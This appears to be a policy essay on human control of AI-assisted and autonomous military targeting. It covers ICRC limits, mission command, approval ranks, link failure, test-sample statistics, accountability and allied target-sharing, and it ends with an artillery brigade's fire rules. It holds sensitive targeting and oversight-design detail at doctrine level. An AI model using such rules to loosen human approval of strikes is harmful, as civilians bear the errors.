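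Commanders have always relied on evidence that someone else selected, but a commander can ask an intelligence sergeant what he left out, and the sergeant can get into trouble for hiding it. Davidovic doubts that people can supervise an agent in real time without help from a second AI tool. This seems too pessimistic for the evidence the agent presents, since an officer could look at the three pictures of blue cloth in a few seconds. Her argument is much stronger for the evidence the agent discards, because there may be thousands of hours of it.

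She considers a ban on such agents unrealistic. Her main example of software that could use them is Anduril's Lattice, though she found no public evidence that it has a language model at its core. Her recommendations include better testing and safeguards that don't depend on a language model's interpretation. For a brigade, this could mean that a fixed rule determines when the software must call an officer, and that someone regularly checks a sample of what the software discarded.

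### For which targets and places software may act

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would first settle what an autonomous weapon may target. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which they would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It would limit other autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. This would exclude a bus carrying troops, which is a military objective only because of how the enemy is using it and may be carrying civilians again when the weapon arrives. Earlier drafts of the Geneva text included this limit, but the chair's final draft did not.

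The proposal would still let armies automate a good deal. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the Red Cross is not asking for a ban on all autonomous weapons. Software may search for a howitzer, which is military by nature, even though the strike will kill its crew. A bridge is usually not military by nature, but an officer can still fire a rocket at its coordinates because the officer has selected the target.

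Ramos would first decide where autonomous weapons may be used. He accepts that they may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is little to confuse them. Patriot's mistakes in 2003 suggest caution even there, since the airspace was full of friendly aircraft. An army needs to restrict both targets and places, because each restriction prevents different errors. If only targets are restricted, to objects that are military by nature, the weapon may still attack a tank parked beside a clinic. Restricting it to empty fields doesn't rule out hitting a tractor. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) observes that forces have generally used autonomous weapons where civilians were absent, and warns that this limit is loosening. Approval for an area should therefore have a time limit, so that it expires before people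 move back in.

### Mission command and the machine subordinate

Many Western armies already delegate through mission command, in which a commander states the intent and subordinates choose how to achieve it. The approach goes back to the Prussian army, and NATO has adopted it. It seems at first to suit machines well, because a mission order gives a purpose, limits and the events the subordinate must report, all of which software could in principle use.

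Hepworth and colleagues test the fit against six principles. They think machines can meet five of them, at least in a limited form: understanding the mission, following the commander's intent, carrying out mission orders, showing disciplined initiative and accepting risk. The exception is mutual trust, because a commander can have confidence in a machine but the machine can't trust the commander. Robert Bunker was more doubtful in 2020 and gave machines only a partial yes on four of the five.

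Their fictional example is a ground robot that carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses a fairly well-hidden route and tells the robot to notify him, with a recommendation, if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round would add 7 per cent. The robot sends a message but is in a radio dead zone, so it takes the detour without waiting for an answer. The commander approves the detour once the message arrives, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

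A good sergeant would have done the same, but the example is convincing largely because the worst likely result was a delay. The commander could approve the detour afterwards, whereas approval to fire a shell has to come before it is fired. Mission command encourages subordinates to depart from the letter of an order when that serves its purpose, but an automated gun must not treat a safety limit that way. A brigade could let the software trade off speed, route, ammunition and choice of battery, but give it no authority to reinterpret a line on the map or a minimum distance from buildings.

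Delegation to a person also depends on things that software lacks. A lieutenant can refuse an unlawful order, may notice that the plan no longer makes sense, and can face a court martial. His commander has trained with him and can guess how he will act in a situation that nobody foresaw. A commander can know how software performed in tests, but the results are a poor guide to how it will act in a situation unlike those tested. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have so far measured shared understanding only on the human side.

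### Who may delegate, and at what rank

Hepworth and colleagues suggest that robots could have something like a rank, to show what each is fit to do. The rank of the person who delegates matters more. Tollast and colleagues expect that junior officers may have to approve most strikes in a big war, but Israel's reported rules in Gaza suggest that giving mid-ranking officers too much latitude is dangerous.

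An army could base the rank needed to approve automatic fire on the worst plausible mistake, not on the type of weapon. The same howitzer might then need a captain's approval to fire automatically into an empty valley and a general's to fire near a town. Junior officers should be free to stop automatic fire at any time. The Cove article would require a second authority for some AI-recommended strikes, and each unit would set that person's rank and role. The second person should probably come from outside the first one's chain of command, because a captain may be slow to contradict a colonel.

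### When the link fails or the tempo rises

A weapon that loses its communications link can stop, come back or carry on. Kate Devitt, who used the term "meaningful human command" in 2023, proposed that people decide in advance which it should do. Hepworth and colleagues explain that her idea came from the directives patients write about their future medical care. For example, a drone locked on to a howitzer might be allowed to finish the attack because a person chose that target seconds earlier.

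A battery should not gain any authority by losing contact with its headquarters. If a broken link lets the guns fire automatically, the enemy can switch them to automatic fire by jamming the link.

Rising tempo creates the same problem. When targets arrive faster than officers can review them, a brigade can drop some, add reviewers or let the software fire unless someone objects. If the brigade always responds by letting the software fire unless someone objects, an enemy with enough decoys can force it to switch to this mode. The commander should decide beforehand how many real attacks would justify the switch, who may order it and when it ends.

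### What a reviewer must see, and for how long

The Cove article offers five draft procedures for units to adapt:

- The operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the name of the model and the source of its data, and the commander acknowledges each one before authorising the strike.
- Staff flag a target if an ally supplied the data, if nobody knows where the data came from, or if engineers recently updated the model. A flag does not stop the strike, but it changes the records that staff must keep and can lead to a review.
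- A second authority must agree to strikes above a set level of risk and, if the unit chooses, to those that an ally's system recommends.
- A legal officer asks five questions, starting with whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI. The last is what the commander would ask with ten more seconds.
- After each strike, the unit records the model, its confidence and the supporting evidence, so that others can look for patterns.

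These questions are sensible, but they don't obviously fit into ninety seconds. In the article's scenario, the legal officer has thirty seconds, or six for each question. Nobody can weigh civilian harm in six seconds unless most of the work is already done. The ally's analysts had been watching the target for sixteen hours, so an Australian lawyer sitting with them could have asked most of the questions before the recommendation arrived and used the last ninety seconds to find out what had changed.

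The question about independent evidence is probably the most valuable, because someone has to go back to the video or the intercepts to answer it. Reading out "94 per cent" is much less useful unless the commander knows how often the model is right when it reports that figure. The flags could also become routine, and they may not protect anyone if they never stop a strike. At Minab, senior commanders reportedly bypassed warnings they could have heeded.

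### How much test evidence is enough

The Red Cross urged states to keep draft clauses that required adequate reliability and tests in "realistic and variable operational environments". Even those clauses would not have set a numerical target, so an army has to choose an acceptable error rate and work out how many tests would show that the software meets it.

Suppose the software makes no wrong attacks in *n* independent tests. The highest error rate *p* that is still plausible, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, comes from:

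(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The army therefore needs about 3,000 error-free tests to show that fewer than one attack in 1,000 goes wrong. It ran the targeting chain 350 times in its 2020 experiment at Yuma. Even 350 perfect runs would show only that the error rate was below about 0.9 per cent, and only for conditions like those in the Arizona desert. Simulation can supply more tests, but they include only the surprises that its designers thought of.

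A software update may also make old test results unreliable. The Cove article says Australia should consider a new legal review whenever engineers update, retrain or replace a targeting model. Repeating the tests would make sense for the same reason. Each update could then require thousands of trials, so armies may have to update less often than their suppliers would like.

### Who answers for an error

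Nobody in these debates proposes to punish a machine. Hepworth and colleagues think the feared responsibility gap is largely an illusion, because people always decide to build and deploy the system. But Davidovic thinks a language model's opacity can make it very difficult, perhaps impossible, to trace a bad outcome to any of those people.

The Cove article relies on command responsibility, the rule that commanders must prevent and punish violations by their subordinates. The rule is awkward to apply to software because it was written for human subordinates who break the law. If a model mistakes a school bus for a rocket launcher and everyone has followed the procedure, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for, although the state may still owe compensation.

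An army can reduce the problem by naming the person responsible for each choice before fighting begins. One officer approves the area, another certifies the software for that terrain, and a third decides how much time reviewers get. If no one is named, investigators will probably blame whoever pressed the button, even if that person had only ten seconds to decide and was working from a bad map.

### How allies share targets

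Allies may use similar words for different procedures. The Cove article compares American, British and NATO wording, which all call for "appropriate" judgement or oversight, with a September 2025 joint statement in which 42 states backed "meaningful human control". Australia did not join that statement. According to the article, Australian commanders in practice follow whatever standard the ally has built into the targeting tool, though they still answer to Australian law.

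The word "approved" is dangerous to share between armies that define it differently. In one army it may mean that an officer studied the video, and in another that nobody objected within twenty seconds. If the second army sends its approved targets to the first, officers there may assume that someone has already studied the video.

An army that passes a target to another should include a record of who looked at it, what they saw, how old the evidence is and which version of the model proposed it. The receiving army can then treat the target as a nomination and check it for itself. This check takes time, but a brigade could save some by accepting an ally's drone video or radar data as evidence and repeating only the decision. Coalitions already let national officers refuse missions that their own governments would not permit, so a separate national check should be familiar.

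### The argument that adversaries will not wait

British officials and others argue that Russia and China will take people out of the kill chain, and that a slower army will lose. The evidence from Russia partly supports them. Russia has probably fielded a weapon, the V2U drone, that nobody can stop after launch, though outsiders don't know what instructions its crews give it. Russia said in Geneva that human control is an important part of complying with the law, but it opposed new restrictions and said each state should decide what form the control takes.

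There is much less evidence about China, which has no comparable combat record because it has not fought a large war since 1979. In 2018 it backed a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but Hepworth and colleagues describe its criteria as technologically and logically implausible, so the ban might have covered no real weapon. In September 2026 China welcomed the experts' report and asked for a next step acceptable to everyone. None of this shows whether Chinese officers approve each strike in exercises or would do so in a war.

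Even if both countries abandoned human approval, the right response would depend on the weapon. Enemy drones that fly without a radio link are a good reason to have automatic defences, because there may be no control signal to jam, but not a good reason to fire automatically at vehicles in a village. Whether an army must match an enemy's speed in attack depends on how many targets it would lose by checking first, which it can estimate for artillery.

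### A brigade sets its levels

Consider an artillery brigade facing enemy howitzers in farmland that civilians have left. Its radars trace incoming shells back to the guns. Locating a gun and choosing a battery takes 30 seconds, aiming and firing takes 60, and the shell flies for another 60, which makes 150 seconds in all. The time left for a person is:

time for judgement = time the gun stays after its first shot − 150 seconds

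If the enemy's crews drive off after five minutes, the brigade's officers have 150 seconds to decide. If the crews leave after two minutes, the brigade's shells arrive 30 seconds late even without a check. A 60-second check makes the shells too late only for guns that stay between 150 and 210 seconds.

The case for automation is stronger in a surge. If 12 guns open fire at once and each stays five minutes, three reviewers who need 60 seconds per target can finish two each within the 150 seconds. The brigade attacks six guns and the other six escape. The commander might therefore decide that in open country the battery will fire unless an officer objects within 20 seconds. Firing identifies a gun more reliably than any picture could, and nobody lives nearby. The main remaining danger is hitting a traveller or a returning farmer, whom the radar cannot detect, so a drone should patrol the area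 while the battery is in this mode.

Then the front moves, and the enemy begins firing from a town. The radar still identifies the guns just as well, but a family may now be on the other side of the wall, so an officer has to see the street. If a drone needs 90 seconds to get there and the officer needs two minutes to study the video, the check takes 210 seconds and the gun escapes.

The brigade can recover some of that time by starting earlier. A small town might have 40 squares and yards large enough to hide a howitzer. At 15 minutes each, one analyst could examine them all in ten hours and note which are next to homes, schools or shelters. If a drone is already overhead when a gun fires, the officer may need only 60 seconds to check for changes. Some guns will still be too close to civilians to attack, and the brigade may have to follow them and strike them on the road out of town. In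 the meantime those guns can kill the brigade's own soldiers, and the commander has to accept that risk when he sets the rule.

His orders might look like this:

| Question | Open country | Town |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides to fire? | The battery fires unless an officer objects within 20 seconds | An officer approves each target |
| What may software attack? | Howitzers that the radar has just seen firing | Nothing; it only proposes targets |
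| Where, and for how long? | An area checked that day, at least 500 metres from buildings, until dusk | Places the analyst has examined, with a drone overhead |
| Who may loosen the rule? | The brigade commander | The division commander |
| What if the link to headquarters fails? | An officer at the battery takes over the veto, or the guns stop | The guns stop |
| What does the reviewer see? | The radar track, the map and the patrol drone's video | Live video, the analyst's notes and the date of the map record |
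| What must tests show? | Fewer than one wrong attack in 1,000, in similar terrain | How many planted errors the reviewers catch |
| Who answers for a mistake? | The commander who approved the area | The approving officer, and the commander who set the time limit |
| What about an ally's target? | The brigade accepts it only with the radar track | It stays a suspected target until a brigade officer has seen it |

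Neither column clearly covers guns at the edge of the town. The software can switch to the town rules by itself whenever a target is near the boundary or the map is out of date, but switching back should require an officer's order.
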